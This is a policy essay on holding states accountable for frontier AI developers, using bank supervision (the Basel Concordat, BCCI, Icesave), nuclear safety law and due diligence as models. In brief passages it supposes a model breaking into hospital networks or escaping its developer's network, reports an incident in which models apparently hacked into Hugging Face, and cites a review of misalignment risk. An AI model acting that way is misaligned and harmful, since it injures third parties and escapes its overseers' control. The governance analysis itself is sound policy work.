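# Making states answer for their AI companies: lessons from bank supervision, nuclear safety and the law of due diligence

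## What it means for a state to answer for an AI company

When a private company could do serious harm abroad, other governments want to know who is watching it. Bank supervisors faced that question in the 1970s as banks spread across borders. Governments addressed it for nuclear power plants in the 1990s, and international courts have dealt with versions of it for most of a century in disputes over pollution and other dangers. The question arises again with artificial intelligence because a handful of companies in a few countries build systems that people almost everywhere can use or misuse.

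### The companies and their promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The definition moves with the technology, so a company that stops improving its models can cease to qualify. Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold usually base it on the amount of computation used in training. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva.

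Very few states are home to such a company. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House. All six are American, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A White House event naturally favours American firms, but a more international pledge at a summit in Seoul two years earlier also drew on few countries. Its first signatories, as listed in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More than half were American, and not all worked at the frontier.

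A company's home state is where it, or its parent, has its legal seat and management. A host state is one where a foreign company operates or sells its services. The United States is OpenAI's home state, and most other countries are host states to it.

These companies mostly give the public a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a frontier developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Seoul pledge, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), made such documents an industry norm. Each company agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the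 law firm Freshfields.

A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company commits to maintaining safeguards for these models that include automatic filters on what they will answer, controls on which users get exemptions from the filters, and security against theft. It also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models.

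Anthropic accurately calls all this "our voluntary framework", since it wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Version 3.4 is the ninth since September 2023. The most important rewrite came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed in the original version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

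That may well be right, but a government elsewhere that had counted on the original promise had no say in the change and nobody to complain to. Some laws now bind developers, such as the California statute whose implementation *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines. But nothing in Anthropic's policy obliges the United States government to check that the company keeps to it, or to explain to another government why it did not.

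Companies can still do a lot voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic made that decision by itself and can end the pause the same way.

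### Harm in one state, authority in another

Suppose a company in state A trains a powerful model and sells access to it worldwide. One night the computer systems of a dozen hospitals in state B go down. Surgeons cancel operations, and some patients die.

The hospital attack could have come about in at least two ways. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where someone deliberately uses a technology in a harmful way that its makers did not intend, from accidents, where the intended use has harmful effects that nobody intended. In the hospital case, misuse would be a criminal gang getting around the model's safeguards and having it write the attack software. An accident would be a malfunction in which the model broke into the hospitals' network while working unsupervised on a long task for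 a customer. Such a malfunction is plausible. OpenAI already faces a class action over a 2026 incident in which its models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

State B can investigate the damage and prosecute the gang if it can find them. It cannot send inspectors into the developer's offices in State A, order tests of the model or stop the company from training the next one. If the company sells nothing in B, B is not even a host state.

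State A has authority over the developer, or could pass a law to get it, but may not want to use it. The developer's profits and jobs are largely in A, along with any military or diplomatic advantage from leading in AI, while the patients who died are in B. A's government may also fear that strict rules will let a rival take the lead. Even Amodei (2026), who asks for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

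American policy in 2026 fits this picture fairly well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures. The one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports, and the president continued to oppose federal legislation. Government review of new models also depends on the companies' consent. A White House meeting with them in August ended in another voluntary framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

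Home states do have some reason to act. A pathogen built with a model's help would not stop at A's border, and the GCSP article argues that governments with very different politics already worry about the same few dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The incentive is weakest where the harm stays abroad, as with the hospitals in B. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the industry's self-governance will not be enough, and that industry-wide minimum standards require governments to step in and coordinate internationally. There is more than one possible answer to what governments would then owe one another.

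### Three meanings of "answerable"

The least B could ask of A is an account. Other states ask what A's regulator knew about the model, who had tested it and whether anyone had warned of such an attack, and A has to reply. A poor reply embarrasses A, but nothing else follows automatically. But states can ask these questions on a regular schedule, before any hospital loses its systems, and A can agree to answer them without admitting fault.

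If B reviews how A supervises its developers and finds the supervision inadequate, it could also bar the company from B's market or admit it only on conditions. Because this hurts the company's business, the company has a reason to ask its own government for better supervision. The pressure depends on how much the company wants B's business, so a small country has less leverage than a large one. Restricting market access also does little to stop a gang that uses the model from outside B.

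Finally, A might owe B a legal remedy, such as compensation. To get one, B has to show that A broke a rule of international law. The rules of attribution decide when private conduct counts as a state's, and the developer's presence on A's territory is not enough on its own. B's complaint would therefore normally be about what A's authorities did or failed to do. A lawsuit by the hospitals against the developer would be a separate matter. In the class action over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and could win without showing that the United States government did anything wrong.

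One of these forms of answerability can apply without the others. A might candidly describe its weak supervision and still owe no compensation, and B might shut the company out without alleging that A broke any law.

### Three precedents

With banks, states rely mainly on their control over access. In 1975 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of leading industrial countries, agreed to a paper on who should supervise banks' operations abroad. The paper came from the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, which revised it in 1983, and it became known as the Concordat (Basel Committee, *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups*, 1992). The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) describes its contents as "recommended guidelines of best practices", which the members undertook to work towards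 as far as their means allowed. The guidelines are addressed to supervisory authorities, and because the Concordat is not a treaty, they create no legal claims between states. Their two principles are that no foreign bank establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. If a host authority finds that a bank's home supervision is inadequate, it should discourage the bank from operating on its territory, forbid it to do so where it has the power, or else impose conditions. A similar rule would suit B, which could apply it using powers under its own law, without A's permission.

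Governments negotiated the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty covering civil nuclear power plants on land, under the International Atomic Energy Agency. It binds the states that join it, and its preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. The treaty holds members to account mainly by requiring each to report on what it has done to carry out each of its obligations. The members meet at least every three years to discuss the reports and ask for clarification. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", and it has no penalties. If two members disagree about what it requires, they consult at a meeting. A state with no reactors can join. By analogy, B would not need its own AI industry to question A about how A regulates its developers.

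Due diligence, the remaining precedent, is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by others, such as a factory whose fumes drift over a border. It has no founding document and belongs to general international law, so it binds states even if they have signed nothing. International courts and tribunals have worked out its content case by case. It mainly supports the legal remedy, because a state that suffers serious harm when its neighbour fails to take reasonable care can bring a claim against that neighbour. Getting the claim heard is harder, since an international court can normally decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the neighbour may not have done so.

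### Supervising a company and guaranteeing it

States do not promise under any of these regimes that their companies will never cause harm. Under Article 9 of the nuclear convention, prime responsibility for the safety of a plant rests with the licence holder, and the state must "take the appropriate steps to ensure" that the holder meets that responsibility. Most of the convention's technical articles use the same wording. A state that took the appropriate steps has met its obligation even if a reactor fails.

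A state can supervise an AI company properly and still fail to prevent harm. This would be true of A if it had examined the model before its release, made the company repair the weaknesses that testers found, and followed up on reports of trouble, but the gang had still taken down the hospitals through a flaw nobody had known about. If A had never looked at the model, it would have supervised badly even if, by luck, no one attacked anything with it, and other states would have every reason to say so.

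There are good reasons to ask states only to supervise. A government that guaranteed its developers' conduct would be insuring decisions that other people make. It would be tempted to take over those decisions or ban such companies, and a company would have less reason to be careful if the state paid for the damage. This arrangement is worse for the hospitals, because if A did everything it reasonably could, they get only what they can recover from the company or the gang.

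Effort is also harder to judge than outcome. Other states can see that a hospital's systems have failed, but they need a shared standard to judge whether A did enough to prevent it. The nuclear convention's preamble could refer to safety guidelines that experts had already worked out internationally and updated from time to time. An agreement on frontier AI would have much less to refer to. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold or which protections will then be needed, and it concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. Until that changes, A will struggle to prove that it demanded enough of its developer, and B will find it just as hard to prove otherwise.

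## Which state is responsible for a company that works across borders

### Herstatt and the first Concordat

On June 26, 1974, West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. Some foreign banks had already paid it German marks that day and did not receive the dollars they were due in New York a few hours later. The Group of Ten's central bank governors created the Basel Committee at the end of that year in response to Herstatt and other disturbances, according to the committee's own history.

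George Blunden, the Bank of England official who first chaired the Committee, explained the danger in a talk three years later. Banks had come to rely on loans from one another as well as on their customers' deposits, so a default by a minor bank could bring down others, including banks abroad. In *International co-operation in banking supervision*, Blunden (1977) thought an international supervisor was out of the question, because supervision was "a jealously guarded national prerogative" that governments were unwilling to give up. The Committee had also decided against a joint reporting system to give early warning of trouble, because it would have duplicated national systems and clashed with some countries' laws. It settled for agreeing which national authority should supervise which part of a bank.

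The resulting paper of September 1975 takes up only four pages in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a collection of conference papers. The Committee did not publish it until March 1981. The paper's basic aim was to ensure that no foreign banking establishment escaped supervision. The Committee conceded that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every situation, and it foresaw that a gap could arise if one authority regarded a foreign office as a bank and the other did not.

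Blunden reported that supervisors in four countries dealt smoothly with the collapse of a banking group in 1976, thanks to contacts they had made in Basel. But the group was small, and Blunden was judging his own committee's work.

### Banco Ambrosiano and the revision of 1983

The gap mattered in 1982, when Banco Ambrosiano, a large bank in Milan, failed. It had set up a holding company in Luxembourg that borrowed from banks around the world. Luxembourg did not regard or supervise the holding company as a bank, and the Italian authorities had no clear view of its business. The year before, in a note accompanying a draft directive (Ente Luigi Einaudi papers), the European Commission had written that neither Italy nor Luxembourg had any provision for supervising a banking group as a whole.

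The planners of the Italian rescue decided to leave out the Luxembourg holding company and the bank's dealings with its foreign affiliates, according to the Italian parliamentary document *Banco Ambrosiano* (Camera dei deputati). On July 5 the commissioners running the bank halted all operations that would have increased its exposure to those affiliates. The holding company defaulted on its loans.

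The Vatican, whose own bank had close ties to Ambrosiano's president, eventually paid $244 million to Ambrosiano's creditors, some 120 banks. It denied any legal responsibility and negotiated a clause stating that it was paying for moral reasons only, Time's *A Moral Duty* reported.

Watanabe writes in *The Development of International Cooperation in Banking Supervision through the Basel Committee*, a study in Japanese, that the affair showed cooperation under the first Concordat did not work well enough. The Committee produced a new version in less than a year. The 1975 version had made it a principle that no establishment should escape supervision, but had treated adequate supervision as merely desirable. The new version made adequacy a principle of equal rank. It also provided that where a bank has a holding company in the middle of its group, the home authority should make sure that the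 holding company is adequately supervised or forbid the bank to operate it.

The home and host authorities are each responsible for checking that the other's supervision is adequate. If the host authority cannot supervise a foreign office properly, the home authority should extend its own supervision as far as practicable or discourage the bank from keeping the office open.

### Who supervises what

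The 1983 allocation depends on the legal form of the foreign establishment. A branch has no legal existence apart from its bank. A subsidiary is a separate company that the bank wholly or mostly owns, and a joint venture is a separate company that two or more parents control.

Which state is responsible also depends on the kind of risk. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay its debts when they fall due. A solvent bank can still fail if it runs out of cash. Foreign exchange positions are assets and debts in other currencies, whose value changes with exchange rates. The table shows how the Basel Committee allocated responsibility, with some of the reasons taken from the 1975 text.

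| | Solvency | Liquidity | Foreign exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch** | Mainly home: the branch is part of the parent bank, so it has no solvency of its own | Host first: it knows the local rules and money market. Home stays involved because the parent often controls the branch's cash | Joint: home checks how the parent monitors the whole group's exposure, and host monitors the exposure of the local office |
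| **Subsidiary** | Joint: it is a separate company under host law, but its losses can weaken the parent | Mainly host: only an authority on the spot can watch cash continuously. Home takes account of any credit the parent has promised | Joint, for the same reason |
| **Joint venture** | Mainly the country of incorporation, for practical reasons, since there are several parents. Joint if one shareholder dominates | Mainly the country of incorporation, as for a subsidiary. Each parent's home authority takes account of what that parent has promised | Joint, for the same reason |

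The biggest change from 1975 concerns supervising the solvency of subsidiaries, which had been mainly the host authority's job. A parent bank can usually let a subsidiary fail under the law and lose only what it invested, but it may feel obliged to help, and may have written a "comfort letter" promising support without a formal guarantee. The home authority therefore cannot judge the parent without knowing how the subsidiary is doing.

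### Consolidated supervision and overlapping duties

Under consolidated supervision, the home authority monitors a bank's risks and capital across all its business worldwide. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Suppose shareholders put $80 million into a bank, and the rules require capital of 8% of loans. The bank invests all of it in a foreign subsidiary. On paper each company now has $80 million of capital, and if each authority looks only at its own company, each will allow $1 billion of loans. The group can then lend $2 billion against the same $80 million, so its true capital is only 4% of its loans. The Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026), a draft chapter that restates the older rules, lists preventing this "double-leveraging" as one of the purposes of consolidated supervision.

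The host authority still supervises the foreign office as an institution in its own right, while the home authority supervises it as part of a group. The Committee describes these duties as "complementary and overlapping". The overlap is useful because the host is more likely to notice when an office too small to show up in the group's accounts is in serious trouble. But the overlap also lets each authority assume that the other is handling the problem.

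Home and host authorities therefore have to share information. A host authority should tell the home authority immediately about serious problems in a local office, and the home authority should warn the host about problems in the parent bank that are likely to affect the office. In *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990), the Basel Committee acknowledged that relatively little information was flowing. It reported that host authorities were short of staff and unsure what home authorities would want to know, while home authorities saw little need to ask about small offices that seemed to be doing well. Secrecy laws in some countries also got in the way.

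The Committee advised setting a low threshold for reporting doubts about a bank's managers or a failure of its internal controls, since either could hide something worse. But it accepted that a home authority could not always be expected to share damaging facts about a parent bank in difficulty, because disclosure might make it harder to restore confidence. This exception is large, since a host authority most needs to hear from the home authority when the parent is in trouble.

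The Concordat is only guidance, and it does not cover rescue lending. A home authority can therefore accept responsibility for supervising a foreign branch without committing to rescue it, and the Concordat does not settle which central bank, if any, should lend to a bank that has run out of cash.

These rules have lasted. The Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), published in draft in February, merged 76 existing guidance documents, including the 1983 Concordat, into a single set and cut their volume by about 75%. The draft was not meant to introduce new expectations, and its chapter on consolidated supervision keeps the 1983 allocation, often word for word. In November a Bank of Japan notice announced that the Committee had finalised the guidelines and was consulting on a technical amendment.

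### Icesave: the right supervisor, and a weak one

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began taking savings online from people in Britain in 2006 and in the Netherlands in 2008, under the name Icesave. Because it used branches, Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising its solvency under both the Concordat and European banking law. By 2008 the three banks had grown to around ten times the size of Iceland's economy. A commission appointed by the Icelandic parliament concluded in 2010 that the country's financial supervisor was not equipped to oversee them.

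Landsbanki failed in October 2008, and several hundred thousand savers abroad lost access to their money. The allocation had worked in that everyone knew which authority was responsible. Kaupthing, another of the three large Icelandic banks, had taken British savings through a subsidiary, so British authorities supervised the subsidiary and British deposit insurance covered its savers. Few customers of either bank had probably thought much about this difference.

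Britain and the Netherlands compensated Icesave's savers and asked Iceland to reimburse them for the European minimum guarantee of about €20,000 per saver. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in two referendums. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European single-market rules in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, then took Iceland to the EFTA Court.

The court ruled in Iceland's favour on January 28, 2013. It held that European law required Iceland to have a deposit-guarantee scheme, but did not require the state itself to pay the savers when a crisis of that size overwhelmed the scheme. The court also rejected a claim that Iceland had discriminated against foreign savers by protecting domestic deposits. Britain and the Netherlands later recovered most of their money from Landsbanki's remaining assets.

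The judgment concerned one directive on deposit guarantees, so the court did not have to decide whether Iceland had supervised Landsbanki with reasonable care. The case is still a warning for any small country that hopes to attract AI developers, and for those developers' customers abroad. A company can outgrow its regulator within a few years, and if it fails, foreign governments may find that the home state was responsible for supervising it but does not have to cover the losses.

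### Finding an AI developer's home

Most frontier developers today have an obvious home country, as OpenAI does in the United States. Responsibility is harder to assign when a company's registration, managers and computers are in different countries, and a company that wants to avoid strict supervision has a reason to spread them out.

A company's place of incorporation is the easiest fact to check, because every company is registered somewhere, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. Bank supervisors know this from shell banks, which often have nothing in the country that licensed them except an agent who provides an address and knows little about the business. Under the 2026 draft chapter, a bank is physically present only where its "meaningful mind and management" is, and international standards forbid supervisors to license shell banks.

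The mind and management of an AI developer are the people who decide whether to start training a model, release it or shut it down. A supervisor who can question these people and order them to stop has far more control over the company than one who only holds its registration papers. Management can be spread across countries, with a research director in London and a chief executive in California, but someone normally makes the final decision.

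The place of training is of limited use in deciding which state is responsible for a developer. Suppose a developer managed in state A trains its next model in a rented data centre in state C, where electricity is cheap. C can inspect the building and, in an emergency, cut the power, which A cannot do. But inspectors learn little about what the machines are computing by walking through the building, and when training ends the developer can copy the model to another country. If training made C the home state, the developer could also choose a new supervisor each time it rented a data centre.

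Booking branches are a rough equivalent in banking. These offices, many of them in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, record business conducted by managers elsewhere. The draft chapter keeps the bank's usual home authority primarily responsible for the branches and gives it access to their books. If the managers are in a third country, the chapter suggests a formal understanding among the three supervisors. If the branch is managed by an unregulated company in that third country, the chapter recommends prohibiting the branch. On this model, C would be a host state. It would let A's inspectors into the data centre, check the centre's physical security and tell A about serious problems there.

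Where a company stores a model's weights matters mainly because they could be stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer with customers around the world may keep copies in many data centres, so their location doesn't identify a single home state. Every state with a copy on its territory should help guard it, and the home state should know where all the copies are.

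If deployment determined the home state, nearly every country in the world would be one, which defeats the purpose. As host states, those countries can still contribute because they know local conditions, which is also why host authorities supervise a bank's liquidity. For example, police in state B will probably hear of a new kind of fraud in the local language before the developer or its home government does.

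The best test of which state is responsible is therefore where the company is managed. States could also require a developer to register in the country where it is managed, much as bank supervisors refuse licences to shell banks.

If the developer in state A registers in state D but its managers and engineers stay where they are, A should remain the home state, because nothing that matters for supervision has changed. If the managers move too, D becomes the home state, and for a time it may have nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. The Committee advises hosts to admit a foreign bank that nobody supervises at home only if they can act as the home supervisor themselves. Similar caution is needed when a developer moves, so state A should keep supervising it until D is ready, and then give D its records. State A may lose its legal power over the company once the managers have left, so it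 would have to make an orderly handover a condition of leaving. Without such a rule, developers could choose a home state for its leniency, much as deep-sea mining companies may look for a convenient sponsoring state.

The developer xAI presents another difficulty because it has been part of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. Both companies are American, so the home state is clear, but a regulator with power over only the AI business could miss a decision by SpaceX's top management or a training run on computers that another part of the group controls. Ambrosiano's supervisors had a similar blind spot. The AI regulator would have to supervise every company in the group that holds the weights, supplies the computing power for training or can overrule the developer's managers. It would also need to talk to the agencies that oversee the rest of the group, as the Concordat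 recommends for groups that combine banks with other businesses.

A single owner with two developers in two states would be harder to deal with. In banking, the equivalent is called parallel-owned banks. They have the same owner and often the same managers but do not form one group, so each has its own home supervisor and nobody supervises the whole. The draft chapter contains a presumption against allowing such structures. It discusses making the supervisor of the largest business the lead, but describes this as unworkable in many countries because the lead may have no right to inspect or give orders abroad. Similarly, no supervisor had a full view of BCCI, the bank whose collapse in 1991 prompted the Committee's minimum standards of 1992.

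### A whole company's risk without a balance sheet

Bank supervisors can consolidate because they measure losses in money. They can add a loss in Luxembourg to a loss in Milan and compare the total with the bank's capital. An AI developer's risks can't be added up this way, because no common unit measures both one model's ability to help someone make a pathogen and another's tendency to break into computer networks. The company also holds no reserve that would absorb the harm.

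A home authority could still keep a complete inventory of every model above a certain level of capability, finished or in training, including where its weights are stored and who can access them. The inventory would also list the safeguards on each product and serious incidents in any country. Anthropic's published reports on the overall risk from its models are a start, but the company writes them itself.

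With an inventory, the authority could look for concentrations of risk, as a bank supervisor checks whether a bank has lent too much to one borrower. If all of a developer's products run on the same model, one way around its safeguards may work in every country at once. The authority could also catch something like double-leveraging. For example, a developer might tell five governments that it has fifty investigators watching for misuse in their country, and each government might be satisfied because it doesn't know that the other four were told about the same fifty people.

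This approach is weaker than bank supervision. A bank supervisor can calculate a capital ratio and demand more capital when a bank carries too much risk. An AI supervisor with a good inventory would know where to look for risk, but would have no figure to show when the total risk had become too high.

The inventory should include models that a developer uses only internally. A model with no outside customers has no host state in the ordinary sense, so if the home authority ignores it, no government supervises it, which breaches the Concordat's first principle. Such a model can still do harm abroad. The model that attacked the hospitals in state B might have been doing research for its own developer when it escaped the company's network, or a foreign intelligence service might have stolen it before its release. A pause in releases, like Anthropic's, does not by itself limit how a company uses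 a new model internally.

Developers can fairly object that research produces many experimental models and that the details are trade secrets. A capability threshold would keep the number of models manageable, but secrecy is a harder problem. Bank supervisors share confidential information on the understanding that the recipient will use it only for supervision, and even they may keep quiet about a parent bank in trouble. A government that regards its developers' best models as a military asset would tell other governments much less.

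The Concordat's division of labour is nonetheless worth copying. The state where a developer's managers make decisions would supervise the whole company and have to report on it to other states, which would monitor what happens on their own territory and share what they learn. Regulators could agree on this as guidance, without a treaty. Few states are home to a frontier developer, so only those few would have to supervise a whole company. The main obstacle is that the most important of them, the United States, does not yet have a federal authority that could do this, since its reviews of new models are still voluntary. Agreeing on the division of labour would not create that authority, but it would help other governments see which state was not meeting its responsibilities.

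## When home supervision is good enough, and what other states may do if it is not

### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The 1983 Concordat advised host countries to refuse or restrict foreign banks that were poorly supervised at home, but it included no agreed test of adequate supervision, and hosts were free to ignore the advice. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) grew large under these rules.

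Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were BCCI SA, chartered in Luxembourg, and BCCI Overseas, chartered in the Cayman Islands. Neither bank did much business in the place that had chartered it, and the managers worked in London. Anthony Nelson, a British Treasury minister, told Parliament that BCCI SA ran 47 branches in 13 countries, BCCI Overseas had 63 in 28 countries, and other companies in the group operated 255 more offices (Hansard, 1992).

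Each authority could regard BCCI as another authority's responsibility. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate investigators' 1992 report on BCCI, explains why. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because the group did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain, considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two, as the Concordat seemed to allow. BCCI's two main banks had different auditors, so no auditor saw the whole group either.

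At least one regulator recognised the problem early. In the mid-1970s John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank regulator, investigated a young man with little money who had applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, and stopped the application. BCCI later got into the United States through front men. In 1981 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy an American banking company after their lawyers gave false assurances that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase.

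From 1988 several of BCCI's supervisors met as a "college", a group of authorities that share information about one bank. Nelson gave some of the credit for exposing the fraud to the college and some to the decision to have a single firm, Price Waterhouse, audit the whole group. But nobody is in charge of a college, and Terence Higgins, another member of parliament, argued in the same debate that BCCI should have had a single lead regulator. He said losses would have been far smaller if Britain had insisted on one.

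In the spring of 1990 Price Waterhouse, BCCI's auditor, told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. According to the Senate investigators, the Bank agreed with BCCI, Price Waterhouse and the government of Abu Dhabi, a major shareholder, to keep this secret while Abu Dhabi covered the losses. The Bank withheld information that the Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. It also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators could not get at them. Regulators closed BCCI, which had about a million depositors, on July 5, 1991, under pressure from a criminal investigation by Manhattan's district attorney.

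Lord Justice Bingham, a senior English judge, led the British government's inquiry. His main criticism, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard, was that the Bank of England had been slow to impose a suitable regime on BCCI and had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead. Nelson stressed that Bingham had not accused the Bank of negligence and had declined to speculate about what firmer action would have achieved. But Bingham held that the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence" if it could not find out how a group did its business. He thought the most important lesson was to outlaw corporate structures that prevent supervisors from seeing clearly what a group is doing.

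The Senate investigators were harsher, including about their own country's regulators. They found that even when each authority knew BCCI had lost billions, none considered it primarily its own problem. Both inquiries nonetheless support the view that a host could refuse BCCI without detecting the fraud. It only had to notice that nobody supervised the whole bank, as Heimann had done some fifteen years before BCCI collapsed.

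### The four standards of 1992

In July 1992 the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into four minimum standards. They were still not a treaty, but the Group of Ten's supervisors now expected one another to observe them, and the Committee urged other countries to observe them too.

Every international bank should have a home authority that "capably performs consolidated supervision". To do this, the authority must be able to obtain information about the bank's worldwide business and confirm for itself that the information is reliable, by inspecting the bank or by other means. It must also be able to block corporate structures that get in the way of supervision, and to stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries, for example where secrecy laws would hide what the office was doing.

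A bank also needs the consent of both the home and the host authority before it opens an office abroad. The home authority consents first, on condition that the host then agrees. Both review the bank's capital and risk management, and they should also check whether the Concordat's usual division of responsibilities suits the bank. An authority that thinks the division is unsuitable must start consultations, and if it stays silent, it has accepted the division. This rule would have made it harder for Luxembourg to treat BCCI's unusual structure as a reason to do nothing.

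Home authorities should have the right to gather information from their banks' offices abroad. The home and host authorities settle this before either consents to a bank opening an office, while each still has something the other wants.

The last standard covers when a host authority should refuse a bank. The host should ask whether it has an understanding with the home authority about gathering information, and whether the home authority has consented to the expansion and can in practice supervise the whole group. If the answers are unsatisfactory and the home authority is not working to improve matters, the host should keep the bank out. It may instead admit the bank with whatever restrictions it thinks necessary, if it supervises the local offices itself as if they stood alone.

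### How a host judges a home authority

The Basel Committee had already given much of this advice in *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983). It recommended that a host always contact the authority in the parent bank's country before letting the bank in. The host should find out whether that authority approved of the new office, how closely it supervised the parent and whether its supervision would extend to the office. If home supervision was inadequate, the host could set conditions for entry, such as minimum capital or a management independent of the parent.

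The 1983 paper also covered banks that are incorporated in one country but do most of their business elsewhere. If the country of incorporation neither supervised such a bank worldwide nor kept itself well informed, the host could treat the bank as if it had no adequate supervisor. This description closely fits BCCI, which closed eight years later. The paper's guidance was good, but supervisors did not have to follow it.

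The United States put a similar test into law. Before 1991 a foreign bank could open a branch with a licence from a single state, and Senate investigators found that BCCI's branches largely escaped the Federal Reserve's scrutiny for that reason. In December 1991 Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which made the Federal Reserve's approval compulsory. The Federal Reserve normally has to find that the bank's home authority supervises it comprehensively and on a consolidated basis. Among other things, it considers whether that authority receives worldwide financial reports, checks the bank's internal controls and examines its dealings with affiliated companies. The Federal Reserve can also close an existing branch if home supervision falls short.

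Congress relaxed the test in 1996 so that the Federal Reserve could approve a bank whose home authority was still working towards consolidated supervision. China Merchants Bank opened a New York branch on this basis after gaining approval in 2007. The Federal Reserve did not find that any Chinese bank met the full standard until 2012, when it found that ICBC did. China had its own reasons to improve bank supervision, so it is hard to know how much American pressure contributed. The American authorities at least had a stated standard and something to offer for meeting it.

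### What the standards left open

The Committee had left information-sharing out of the minimum standards because it held that supervisors could only decide case by case what to share. Supervisors promised only to cooperate as best they could. The omission was serious after an affair in which the Bank of England had withheld information from the Federal Reserve. No independent body checked whether countries met the standards, either. Bingham called for such monitoring in October 1992, and Nelson told parliament that Britain would propose reviews by groups of fellow supervisors. In their report that December, the Senate investigators still saw a lack of international accountability for banks that operate across borders.

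Four years later, a joint working group of the Basel Committee and the Offshore Group of Banking Supervisors reported on how well the standards were working. *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) found that secrecy laws still kept some home authorities from getting the information they needed, and that some countries did not allow foreign inspectors at all. Gaps in supervision remained, including booking offices that none of the countries involved supervised properly. Host authorities still had no common standard for judging a home authority. In 1993 and 1994 the Committee had surveyed supervisors about their practices, but the answers were subjective and unverified.

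The working group therefore wrote a checklist. A host should ask, for example, whether the home authority can verify what a bank reports, whether it can inspect offices in other countries, and whether it has a record of dealing effectively with problems. But the group could not agree on who should apply the checklist for everyone. It was not keen to use rating agencies or accounting firms. The Committee did not want the job either, because banks and depositors might take its approval as a guarantee, so proposals to certify whole jurisdictions were left to regional groups.

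Each host had to decide for itself whether home supervision was good enough. The working group accepted that two hosts could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same home authority, because a host with few staff has to rely more on the home authority's supervision. The rule makes sense, but it means that the authorities least equipped to judge home supervision have to judge it most carefully.

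### Can a home authority check a developer's word?

Suppose state A created an authority to supervise its AI developers. To meet the 1992 standards, the authority would have to verify the developers' safety reports, not just collect them. A bank examiner can verify a bank's reports by picking a loan, reading the file and checking whether the borrower is paying. The nearest thing in AI is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

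In October 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the company's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

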